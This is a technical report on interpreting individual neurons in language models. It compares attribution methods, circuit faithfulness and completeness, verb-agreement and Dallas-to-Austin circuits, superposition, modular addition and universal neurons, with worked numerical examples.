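The output in these formulas can be any number the model computes. If it is another neuron's activation, attribution shows what made that neuron fire. The calculation is especially simple for the neuron's value before the nonlinear function, because that value is the dot product of the neuron's input weights with the residual stream, which is the sum of earlier components' outputs. If normalization is held fixed, each component's share is the dot product of its output with those weights.

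For example, take the neuron with input weights (1, −2, 0.5) and the stream (2, −1, 1). Suppose one attention head added (1, 0, 0), a second added (0, −1, 1), and everything else added (1, 0, 0). Their shares of the dot product are 1, 2.5 and 1, which add up to 4.5, so the second head contributed most.

Neo and colleagues used this score to study next-token neurons, whose output weights closely match one token's vector. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 neurons that matched best in each of the last five layers. They cut text from the beginning of each neuron's top prompts, keeping at least 80 per cent of the activation, and left out prompts still longer than 100 tokens. On each remaining prompt, they called a head active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads.

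Some heads activated a neuron only in particular contexts. One helped activate the "as" neuron in "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as". The neuron for "number" received input from one head in phrases like "debuted at number one" and from another in phrases like "passport number". Attribution scores separate these uses by what caused the activation, whereas a list of the neuron's top examples would mix them.

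To test such patterns, the researchers chose heads that were active on between 25 and 75 per cent of a neuron's top prompts. GPT-4 described what distinguished the prompts on which a head was active, then used the description to predict the head's activity on ten new prompts. The score is the average of the share of "active" predictions that were right and the share of "inactive" predictions that were right, so guessing should give about 0.5. The average for GPT-2 Large was 0.571 with 10 prompts per description, 0.575 with 20 and 0.565 with 30. Averages were above a random baseline in all the GPT-2 and Pythia models tested, but most descriptions cannot have been very accurate. GPT-4 often failed on heads that respond to repeated phrases, because each prompt repeated a different phrase.

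The score also needs a causal check because it measures only what a head adds to the neuron's input, not whether the prediction depends on that head. When Neo and colleagues set individual heads to zero, the probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head was active than where it was not. The difference was statistically clear in all three GPT-2 sizes they tested, but the falls were small compared with the original probabilities.

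The dot product measures only the head's direct effect on the neuron, though the head may also affect it indirectly through the heads and MLP blocks in between. The formula includes heads in the neuron's own layer, which is correct for GPT-2. In Pythia, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so a head cannot activate a neuron in its own layer and a high score for such a pair would be meaningless.

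Arora and colleagues also use RelP to score connections between neurons. They multiply the earlier neuron's activation by the gradient of the later neuron's activation with respect to it. The result includes indirect routes through the MLP blocks in between unless they stop gradients from passing through those blocks. They then divide the result by the later neuron's activation and multiply it by that neuron's own score. If an earlier neuron accounts for 2 of a later neuron's activation of 4, and the later neuron's score for the final output is 3, the connection accounts for 2/4 × 3 = 1.5 of the output.

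### Choosing the output, the baseline and the prompts

The same neuron can get very different scores depending on three choices, and a score means little unless the researcher states all of them.

The output has to be a single number, such as a logit difference or the probability of one token. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives the correct one a probability p. The gradient of p is then p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. This multiplier is the same for every neuron on a given prompt, so attribution patching ranks the neurons in the same order with either output. The order can change when scores are averaged over several prompts, because the multiplier is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. An average based on probabilities therefore gives the more confident prediction about 25 times less weight. A logit difference weights both prompts equally,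 but it requires a rival token, which may be hard to choose if many continuations are plausible. Arora and colleagues sometimes avoided this choice by using the sum of the five highest logits. However, a neuron that raised every logit equally would then get a high score without changing the prediction.

As with exact ablation and patching, what the score measures depends on whether the baseline is zero or a matched prompt. If a neuron for nouns has an activation of 2 on "parents" and 1.9 on "parent", and the gradient is 1, its score is 2 with the first baseline and 0.1 with the second. The matched prompt removes what the two texts have in common, which helps in studying grammatical number but would hide a neuron that the model needs for both forms. With matched prompts, the score also depends on which prompt is used to compute the gradient. In the example with max(0, h − 1), swapping the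 two prompts changes the size of the score from 3 to 0.

Finally, the choice of prompts affects which effects show up in the average. A neuron that adds 2 to the output on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average score of zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the absolute values, which would give 2 but not show the direction of the effect. Absolute values don't help with a neuron that matters on only one prompt, for instance because it responds to one person's name. If its effect is 5 on that prompt and zero on 99 others, its average is 0.05, and a researcher who looked only at the averages would probably never test it.

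## Peak activation and attribution compared

A neuron's peak activations and its attribution scores measure different things, and they can rank the same neurons in very different orders. Suppose a model has four neurons, and the logit difference m depends on their activations like this:

m = 0.1·h₁ + 3·h₂ + 4·min(1, h₃ + h₄)

On one prompt the activations are 8, 1.5, 1 and 1, so m = 0.8 + 4.5 + 4 = 9.3. The last term cannot rise above 4, and either neuron 3 or neuron 4 is enough to bring it there. With a baseline of zero, the neurons get these scores:

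| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 8 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Ablation, one neuron at a time | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Integrated gradients, all neurons together | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 9.3 |
| Restoring one neuron, with the others at zero | 0.8 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 13.3 |

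Neuron 1 has the highest activation on the prompt but supplies less than a tenth of m. The size of an activation also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying neuron 2's input weights and constant by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 does not change what a ReLU model computes. But the neuron's activation rises from 1.5 to 15, which moves it to the top of the ranking, while its contribution stays at 4.5. Activations are therefore better for comparing how one neuron responds to different texts than for comparing different neurons on the same text.

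Ablation measures how much the prediction loses when one neuron is removed, so neurons 3 and 4, which can replace each other, score zero. Integrated gradients, with all four neurons moving together, divides all of m among them. The last row measures what each neuron could contribute alone, so it counts twice the contribution of 4 that neurons 3 and 4 share.

The last four rows don't show what the neurons respond to. Neurons 3 and 4 would get the same scores whether both detected plural nouns or one detected plural nouns and the other French. Their top examples could distinguish these cases.

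Activation and influence also differ greatly in real models. In BERT, the neurons that Dai and colleagues chose by activation had almost no effect on the model's recall of the facts they studied, unlike those chosen by integrated gradients.

### Scoring a set of neurons

Because neurons can replace each other, it is safer to test a whole set than to add up individual scores. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used two measures for this, which Arora and colleagues adopted. Both start with a proposed circuit C and replace some activations with their averages over a dataset. For faithfulness, the researchers replace everything outside the circuit:

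faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit keeps its own activations, m(M) is the value for the intact model, and m(∅) is the value when every unit has its average activation. Completeness uses the same formula, but the researchers replace the circuit's activations and keep everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since the rest of the model should not be able to produce the behaviour without it. This measure is unrelated to the conservation property of attribution scores that is also called completeness.

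In the four-neuron model, taking zero as each neuron's average, five possible circuits score as follows:

| Neurons in the circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Neurons 2 and 3 reproduce 91 per cent of the behaviour, but removing them still leaves 52 per cent, because neuron 4 compensates for the loss of neuron 3. Measuring only faithfulness would not reveal this. The best three-neuron circuit depends on the measure. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 are perfectly faithful, but neurons 2, 3 and 4 are much closer to complete. Integrated gradients with all neurons moving together selects neurons 2, 3 and 4. Ranking by activation or by ablation selects either neurons 1, 2 and 3 or neurons 1, 2 and 4.

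Both measures are ratios of averages, so errors on different prompts can cancel. If two prompts have the same normal logit difference, and a circuit produces 0.5 times that value on one and 1.5 times on the other, its faithfulness is still 1. A circuit can also score above 1 if it leaves out neurons that reduce the logit difference.

### Verb agreement in Llama

Arora and colleagues used these measures to find out how few units could control verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They had four kinds of sentence:

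| Structure | Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

Each sentence had a partner that differed in whether the relevant noun was singular or plural. For every structure, the researchers averaged the attribution scores over 300 training pairs and took the highest-scoring units as the circuit. They then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs. They repeated this with circuits of different sizes to get a curve for each type of unit, and averaged the curves over the four structures.

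With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder units. RelP, which treats parts of the model as constants in the backward pass, closed this gap. It gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons, and it needed one backward pass instead of the ten used with integrated gradients.

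These counts treat the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Llama has 458,752 neurons, so a five-word prompt has about 2.3 million units, and 200 units are fewer than one in 10,000 of them. However, the test replaces only MLP activations. The attention heads still move information between positions, so the 200 units control the choice of verb but are not the whole mechanism behind it.

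The result does not depend on having matched pairs. When the researchers computed attribution from the original sentences alone, with a baseline of zero, MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than the other sets of coordinates, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The same was true when they ablated to zero instead of the average. The integrated-gradients scores of MLP activations had more extreme values than those of the other coordinates, which helps explain why a few neurons were enough. High-scoring MLP activations were spread through the model's layers, while high-scoring MLP outputs were mostly in the last two.

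A program can easily handle a circuit of 200 neurons, but a person would find it hard to interpret, and it has far more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues scored up to 500,000 connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to get a faithfulness above 80 per cent. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

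### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To see whether people can understand such circuits, Arora and colleagues prompted the chat version of the same model with "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering "Austin" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had already studied this task in another model, using a separately trained replacement for its MLP blocks.

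The researchers scored every neuron with RelP, using a zero baseline and the sum of the five highest logits as the output. They kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of that sum. They also removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, as expected of some neurons with a zero baseline.

This left 257 neurons. The researchers read the written descriptions that Choi and colleagues had produced for Llama's neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, which match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found:

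| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

To test each group, the researchers multiplied the activations of all its neurons by a number between −4 and 4, a technique called steering. Steering every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' names. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capital of a different state.

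They also steered a single neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23, which had the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group. Its description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by numbers from 0 to 2 across 50 questions of the same form. In most of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

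### Attribution chose the neurons, top examples named them

Attribution reduced the 458,752 neurons to 257, but it could not supply names such as "Texas". Those came from descriptions that a language model had written from top examples. The account of how Llama gets from Dallas to Austin therefore needs both methods and has the weaknesses of both. If a neuron's top examples misrepresent how it behaves on ordinary text, its name in the circuit will be misleading.

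The hand-picking makes the circuit look tidier than it does from the attribution results alone. The researchers chose the 23 neurons, 9 per cent of those above the threshold, because their descriptions made sense. They also had six categories from the earlier study to compare them with. Their account of the circuit leaves out the other 234 neurons that passed the same threshold.

Some of the group names also describe their neurons only loosely. The "Dallas" group contains a neuron that responds primarily to Houston, and the "say Austin" group contains one for words ending in "un". These neurons may well contribute to the answer, since Houston is also in Texas and "Austin" ends in a similar sound. But someone who saw only their descriptions would be unlikely to name them "Dallas" and "say Austin".

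The steering results are better evidence than the names, because the descriptions were written without knowledge of the steering results. Suppressing two neurons named "Texas" moved the answer to the capital of another state, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the researchers steered the six groups on a single question, and they could choose a different multiplier for each group. Large multipliers can also push activations outside their normal range. A useful control would steer random groups of the same size from the other 234 neurons and count how often the top answer changed. The test of neuron 8079 is more convincing because it used 50 questions and the same range of multipliers throughout.

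Arora and colleagues also published an unfiltered list of neurons for agreement across a prepositional phrase, taken from a circuit of 500 units. This list gives a better idea of what a researcher finds than selected examples do. Many of the automatic descriptions have no obvious connection to grammar. For example, one of the top neurons at the subject's position is described as responding to production processes in the chemical industry, and another to the word "Times".

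In some cases the automatic description was at fault. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 has the highest score at the subject's position. Its descriptions mention the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and references to objects or concepts. When the researchers read its top examples themselves, they saw that its negative activations came from plural English subjects, such as "they". Another neuron was described as responding to words for qualities or categories, but it activated on plural nouns in several languages. The researchers knew that attribution had selected these neurons for verb agreement, which probably made the pattern easier to notice but may also have made them more inclined to see grammar in a mixed list.

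### A role that the descriptions missed

The two methods disagree more clearly on addition. Arora and colleagues asked the chat model to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, for a total of 10,000 problems. They computed each neuron's attribution score on each problem and looked for neurons whose scores depended on the last digit of the sum.

They measured this with AUROC, here the probability that a neuron's score is higher on a problem whose sum ends in a given digit than on one whose sum does not. The score predicts the digit well when the AUROC is far from 0.5 in either direction. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 had an AUROC of 0.999 for sums ending in 1, but its description is about the word "and" before items in a list.

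Searching thousands of neurons for a pattern will produce some false matches. To check for this, the researchers looked for neurons that depended on the remainder after dividing the sum by each number from 2 to 9. Dividing by 3, 7 or 9 gave values between 0.4 and 0.6. Only 2 and 5 gave strong results, and because both divide 10, their remainders depend only on the sum's last digit. The last-digit neurons are therefore unlikely to be an accident of the search.

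Their descriptions missed the role mainly because of the texts they were based on. Sums are rare in ordinary text, so a neuron's top examples can easily all show other uses. One description does hint at the role. Neuron 10436 in layer 28 is a good indicator of sums ending in 7, and its description mentions years in texts about American presidents, such as 2017 and 1797. In both, the part of the year that activates the neuron comes just before a 7.

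The researchers might also have found these neurons through peak activation if they had recorded activations on the 10,000 problems. Attribution scores depend partly on activation, and most of the last-digit neurons had scores close to zero on sums with other endings, as they would if they were inactive on those sums. Attribution adds evidence that the neurons affect the answer as well as track it. But someone still had to suspect that the last digit mattered and label the problems accordingly.

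### Do influential neurons have sharper peaks?

An exploratory 2026 study of Gemma-2-2B looked at whether the neurons that attribution selects are easier to read than most. If so, a researcher could ignore the unreadable majority. The study scored neurons by attribution patching, comparing a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas with the same prompt about San Francisco.

The study recorded the activations of all 239,616 neurons on a small set of related prompts. For each neuron, it divided the highest activation by the standard deviation of the neuron's activations in the same prompt. This ratio averaged 7.95 for the top-ranked neurons and 4.13 for all neurons, so the influential neurons had sharper peaks. But they were also active on slightly more tokens (12.1 per cent compared with 9.5 per cent), so they were not more selective in every sense.

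One neuron in the study resembles neuron 1 in the four-neuron example. It had one of the largest negative activations in its layer, but it was not among the main contributors to "Austin" by attribution. Ablating it lowered the logit of "Austin" relative to "Dallas" by only about 0.14.

The evidence linking influence to sharp peaks is only suggestive, because the whole project took about 20 hours and used only a handful of prompts for this comparison. Within each group, the standard deviation of the sharpness values was larger than their average. Part of the link may also come from the score itself, since the score is higher for larger changes between two prompts and a neuron with a tall peak has more room to change. The author was not sure how general the finding was or how readable such neurons would be on other tasks. A sharp peak also doesn't guarantee a single meaning, as the neuron for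 "Schönheit" and "prime factors" in Pythia-70M shows.

### Circuits of neurons in small models

The Llama and Gemma models are larger than any GPT-2 model and have gated neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gates may let a model store more features without making its activations less sparse. If so, circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gates, might need a larger share of the neurons.

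An early result for Pythia-70M seems to point that way. Marks and colleagues, who introduced the agreement benchmark later used for Llama, needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's performance, but fewer than 100 sparse autoencoder units to explain most of it. However, they use "neuron" for any coordinate of a vector inside the model, whether or not it comes after a nonlinear function. Their neurons were the coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, the same vectors their autoencoders covered. The figure of 1,500 is therefore not a count of neurons as this report defines them.

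Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the comparison with RelP and again needed roughly 1,500 neurons for half of the performance. The better attribution method did not make these circuits much smaller, whereas switching from MLP outputs to MLP activations in Llama made that model's circuits 100 times smaller. The high count in Pythia-70M is therefore more likely due to the choice of unit than to the attribution method. Repeating the experiment on Pythia-70M's MLP activations would test this directly.

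*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* used MLP activations in Pythia-1B, which is smaller than GPT-2 XL. The researchers studied sentences that begin like "The keys to the cabinet", where another noun comes between the subject and the verb. They used RelP with a zero baseline on 400 training pairs to find candidate neurons, then tested them by intervention. Scoring every neuron in the model at one token position took about 40 seconds on one GPU.

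Their final circuit contains 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. The head carries the subject's grammatical number to the end of the prompt, where the other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, affect the choice of verb.

The researchers scored the circuit by necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the logit difference that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with averages. It is close to one minus completeness, so higher is better. On 192 new pairs, the replacement lowered the difference from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78 per cent. For sufficiency, they gave the circuit its activations from the partner sentence, whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. If the circuit carried all the information about number, the difference would change from 3.48 to −3.48. It reached −2.29, 83 per cent of the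 way.

The same interventions on all the MLP neurons in these layers and positions, together with the head, gave 83 and 88 per cent. The 18 neurons therefore do nearly as much as a set about 6,000 times as large. The circuit also worked on sentences that the researchers had not used to find it:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Across a prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
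| Subject relative clause ("The guard that liked the doctor") | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause ("The guard that the doctor liked") | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

It failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Some of the eight later neurons may depend on the prompt ending in a noun.

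Building this circuit also involved hand-picking. The researchers added a few neurons found with another method, for a total of 21 candidates, then removed three that made little difference. They describe several steps as judgment calls and do not claim that the circuit is the smallest or best possible. They also don't regard it as complete, since a second attention head and some neurons at the preposition carry information about number too. But they selected neurons for their effect on the verb and tested the circuit on new sentences. In the Dallas example, the selection depended on whether the descriptions made sense, which is harder to check.

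The 18 neurons in Pythia-1B are not directly comparable with the 200 in Llama, because the 200 gave near-perfect scores, while the 18 cover one route through the model and leave about a fifth of the effect unexplained. The 18 are still good evidence that attribution can find small and effective groups of neurons in a model without gates.

The selection was also fairly stable over training. For several saved copies of Pythia-1B, the researchers looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons at the subject that reached at least 50 per cent on both necessity and sufficiency. The group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were in the earlier group, 20 were in the later one, and 18 were in the group at the end of training. In ten training runs of Pythia-410M, the circuits also tended to shrink after the model learned agreement,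 except in two runs where training temporarily became unstable. A circuit of a given size therefore describes one saved copy of a model, even when behaviour hardly changes between copies.

As in Llama, the researchers needed activations to tell what the chosen neurons respond to. They labeled the ten neurons at the subject "plural detectors". This label is based on more direct evidence than an automatic description is, but it covers only the contrast they set out to study. Top examples from a large corpus could show whether the same neurons also respond to something unrelated to plurals.

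## Representations spread over many neurons

Attribution often picks out a group of neurons, as it did for verb agreement, but it does not show why the model uses several neurons instead of one. There are at least four possible reasons, and they can look alike to a researcher who studies one neuron at a time:

| | Example | Neurons that activate when the property is present | What else activates each neuron |
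|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Three neurons for French text | All three | Nothing |
| Composition | Neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer", which together identify living female footballers | All three | Texts that fit only its own part, such as those about male footballers |
| Union | Neurons for footballers, basketball players and ice hockey players, which together cover athletes | One of the three | Nothing |
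| Superposition | Three neurons for the phrase "social security" | All three | Unrelated phrases, different for each neuron |

A redundant neuron passes every test except ablation, which has no effect because the other two neurons perform the same function. Gurnee and colleagues suggest looking for duplicates by removing the best neuron from the candidates, retraining the sparse probe, and repeating. If the second probe does as well as the first, the removed neuron had a duplicate. A neuron that is part of a union has high precision and low recall for the whole property. In composition and superposition, each neuron has high recall and low precision, so you can distinguish these two cases only by examining the false positives.

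### Why composition and superposition compete

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains the difference between composition and superposition with coloured shapes, an example Thorpe devised for neuroscience in 1989. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off.

| Code | Neurons needed | What a red circle activates |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | The "red circle" neuron |
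| Compositional | 8 | The "red" neuron and the "circle" neuron |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary pattern, such as off-on-on-off |

The local code needs many neurons, but it can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. In the compositional code, these two objects would activate the "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" neurons, and so would a blue circle and a red square. The dense code needs the fewest neurons, but a later neuron usually can't pick out all the red objects by taking a weighted sum.

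The example also shows how a probe can mislead. In the local code, a probe for "red" would work perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red objects. Olah argues that this network still has no "red" feature, only four narrower features that the probe combines.

Ten on-off neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. If features can occur in any combination, ten features use up all of these patterns. If only one feature can be present at a time, each pattern can stand for a different feature, so the neurons can represent about a thousand. Most real features fall between these extremes. They are rare and seldom occur together, which leaves many patterns free to store other features in superposition.

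### From superposition to polysemantic neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a small artificial model whose neurons are polysemantic because it stores extra features in superposition. The general argument is the pigeonhole principle. If a layer of 2,048 neurons represents 10,000 phrases, and each phrase activates at least one neuron, the average neuron must respond to at least 10,000 / 2,048 ≈ 4.9 phrases. If each phrase activates three neurons, the average is 14.6.

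The converse does not follow. Suppose a model has two features, x and y, and two neurons:

h₁ = 2x + y
h₂ = x + 2y

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic if the features are unrelated. But there are only as many features as neurons, and a later layer can recover x exactly as (2h₁ − h₂)/3. The neurons are polysemantic because the features are not aligned with them. One would expect the same of BERT's coordinates, which were no easier to interpret than random directions.

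Superposition can also occur when each feature uses only one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. A text is rarely both, so the model could use the rest of the residual stream to distinguish the two features.

A researcher can show that a neuron is polysemantic by studying that neuron alone. Showing superposition is harder because it requires evidence that the whole layer represents more features than it has neurons.

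### The "social security" neurons

"Social security" is two tokens, but the phrase means something quite different from either word. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons in Pythia models that activate on the phrase but not when only one of its words is present. They found three in the same layer that mostly fit. However, each also activated on many unrelated phrases, and more strongly on some of them than on "social security". The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers had observed.

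In a simplified version, each neuron has an activation of 1 on the phrase and on one unrelated phrase:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Phrase A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Phrase B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Phrase C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later neuron that computes ReLU(sum − 1.5) has an activation of 1.5 on "social security" and zero on the other phrases, so it detects that phrase cleanly even though none of the three neurons it sums does so alone.

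The usual methods would each give a partial account of neuron 1:

- **Top examples** would mix "social security" with phrase A. If phrase A's activation were 1.5 instead of 1, it could fill the whole list, although the sum for phrase A would still be only half of the sum for "social security".
- **Ablation** on a text with "social security" would lower the later neuron's activation from 1.5 to 0.5. Neuron 1 would seem to supply two thirds of the activation, and so would neurons 2 and 3.
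- **Attribution** to the later neuron, with a baseline of zero, would give each of the three neurons a score of 1 with attribution patching, or 0.5 with integrated gradients if all three move together. Either way it would find the right group, but a researcher who used only prompts about social security would have no reason to suspect that neuron 1 also responds to phrase A.

If each phrase is represented by a group of three neurons, 2,048 neurons could represent nearly 700,000 phrases without any two groups sharing more than one neuron. Each neuron would then belong to 1,023 groups. Real models have to tolerate some noise, so they probably store far fewer phrases, but the calculation shows why a neuron's top examples might never reveal a single shared meaning.

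The code works because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. If phrases A, B and C could occur at the same position, together they would activate all three neurons, just as "social security" does. Gurnee and colleagues expect superposition to be less common for features that often occur together. They also expect it to be less common for features that vary in degree, because a weak activation could mean either a small amount of the right feature or interference from another one.

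The three neurons show that Pythia spreads a phrase over polysemantic neurons, but not, by themselves, that the layer has more features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues support this second claim partly with a counting argument. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably recognizes more than 5 million people's names, in addition to its other features. They also derived that neurons detecting phrases in superposition should have large input weights and strongly negative constants b, which keep the neurons inactive unless several inputs activate them together. In all the Pythia models they examined, this pattern was much more pronounced in the early layers.

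The model may also use more than three neurons for the phrase. For a typical compound word, one to five neurons stood out as the best detectors, but all of the top 50 did well. Combining many more neurons than a probe needs could widen the gap between the right phrase and the wrong ones, leaving less noise for later layers. If the model does this, ablating the best three could leave much of the representation in place.

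### A model that adds on a circle

A model sometimes spreads a computation over many neurons even when it has more than it needs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to zero after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7 instead of 120. The model was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer the rest almost perfectly.

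The researchers found that it treats each number as an angle. With frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it k/113 of the way around a circle. The model uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of them, it does the following:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. Its attention and MLP blocks combine these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
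3. Its output weights compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer c. The result is the cosine of the difference, which is 1 if c is correct.

The logit for c is a weighted sum of the five cosines. With equal weights, three possible answers to 100 + 20 would score as follows:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
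| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 85 | −0.52 | 0.54 | −0.31 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.5 |

At frequency 42, the answers 7 and 85 have almost the same score, at 1 and 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a cosine is nearly flat around its peak, so one frequency cannot clearly separate the right answer from its neighbours on the circle. The other frequencies separate them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the same kind of scoring in a transformer that learned modular multiplication.

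The neurons are periodic too. Neuron 0's activation rises and falls with frequency 42 as either input changes. This pattern would be hard to discover from the inputs that activate the neuron most. For example, if a simpler neuron depended only on a, with activation ReLU(cos(2π × 42a/113)), its five strongest inputs would be 0, 35, 78, 43 and 70, with activations between 0.994 and 1. These numbers look arbitrary, and 52 others would also activate the neuron. Nanda and colleagues could see the pattern because they plotted the activation for every pair of inputs. A language model has far too many possible inputs for such a plot, and text has no natural order that would reveal a periodic pattern.

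The researchers found the sum a + b only in combinations of neurons. They took ten weighted sums of the MLP activations, two for each of five frequencies. Each closely matched a sine or cosine of the angle for a + b, which explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of its variance. When they removed the five frequencies from the model, its performance fell to chance, while removing all other frequencies improved it slightly.

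### How the neurons add up to an answer

Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the MLP block produces these sums. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for a similar model that adds modulo 59 and always gives a and b equal attention. Each neuron in that model has a main frequency and a phase φ, an angle that determines where its wave peaks. Leaving out scale factors,

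activation = ReLU(cos(½ × angle of (a + b) + φ))

effect on the logit of c = activation × cos(angle of c + 2φ)

A neuron's output weights are fixed, so it favours the same answers whenever it is active, whatever a and b are. Only the sum over neurons can favour the right one. Suppose there are eight neurons with phases 45 degrees apart, and the correct answer is at 60 degrees. Four of the neurons are active:

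| Phase φ | Activation | Angle of the answer it favours | Effect on the logit at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.87 | 0° | 0.43 |
| 45° | 0.26 | 270° | −0.22 |
| 270° | 0.50 | 180° | −0.25 |
| 315° | 0.97 | 90° | 0.84 |

No single neuron's output peaks at 60 degrees, but the sum of their outputs peaks at about 63. Yip and colleagues show that with more neurons, the sum approaches an integral that peaks exactly at the right answer. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under the curve in this integral. In their main model, the phases were spread fairly evenly, and the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. They report that the results also hold in 150 other models.

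The example shows how attribution can mislead. If the output is the logit of the correct answer, two of the four neurons get negative scores and appear to work against that answer. Removing them would raise its logit from 0.80 to 1.27, but it would also move the peak from 63 degrees to 48, further from the correct answer. The two neurons are useful because they lower the logits of wrong answers more than they lower the logit of the correct one.

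Modular addition does not fit any of the four cases neatly. The model has 512 neurons to represent ten main quantities, so it can't be spreading those quantities out for lack of neurons. It seems to need many neurons because each one can make only a crude contribution to a smooth curve. Some structure still lines up with single neurons, since Nanda and colleagues explained over 85 per cent of the variance in each of 433 neurons with a single frequency.

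The account may not hold for other models. Yip and colleagues' model has simpler attention than Nanda and colleagues', so the two MLP blocks may work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers found different mechanisms when they changed the training settings. The account may also be hard to extend to language models, because language has few quantities as regular as an angle on a circle.

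### Neurons that recur across training runs

One way to look for structure that lines up with neurons in a language model is to train the same model again from different random seeds. If a neuron's activation pattern is an accident, it should not reappear. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five training runs of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium.

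They recorded activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first run, they found the neuron in each other run whose activations correlated most with its own. They then repeated the search among random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the best correlation found there. If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 and the best random mixture has 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its average excess over the four other runs was above 0.5.

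In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) counted as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26 per cent) but higher in GPT-2 Small (4.16 per cent). The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some activated on a particular letter, one activated when the previous token contained a comma, and another activated in medical texts. Universal neurons were also inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that respond to a single feature.

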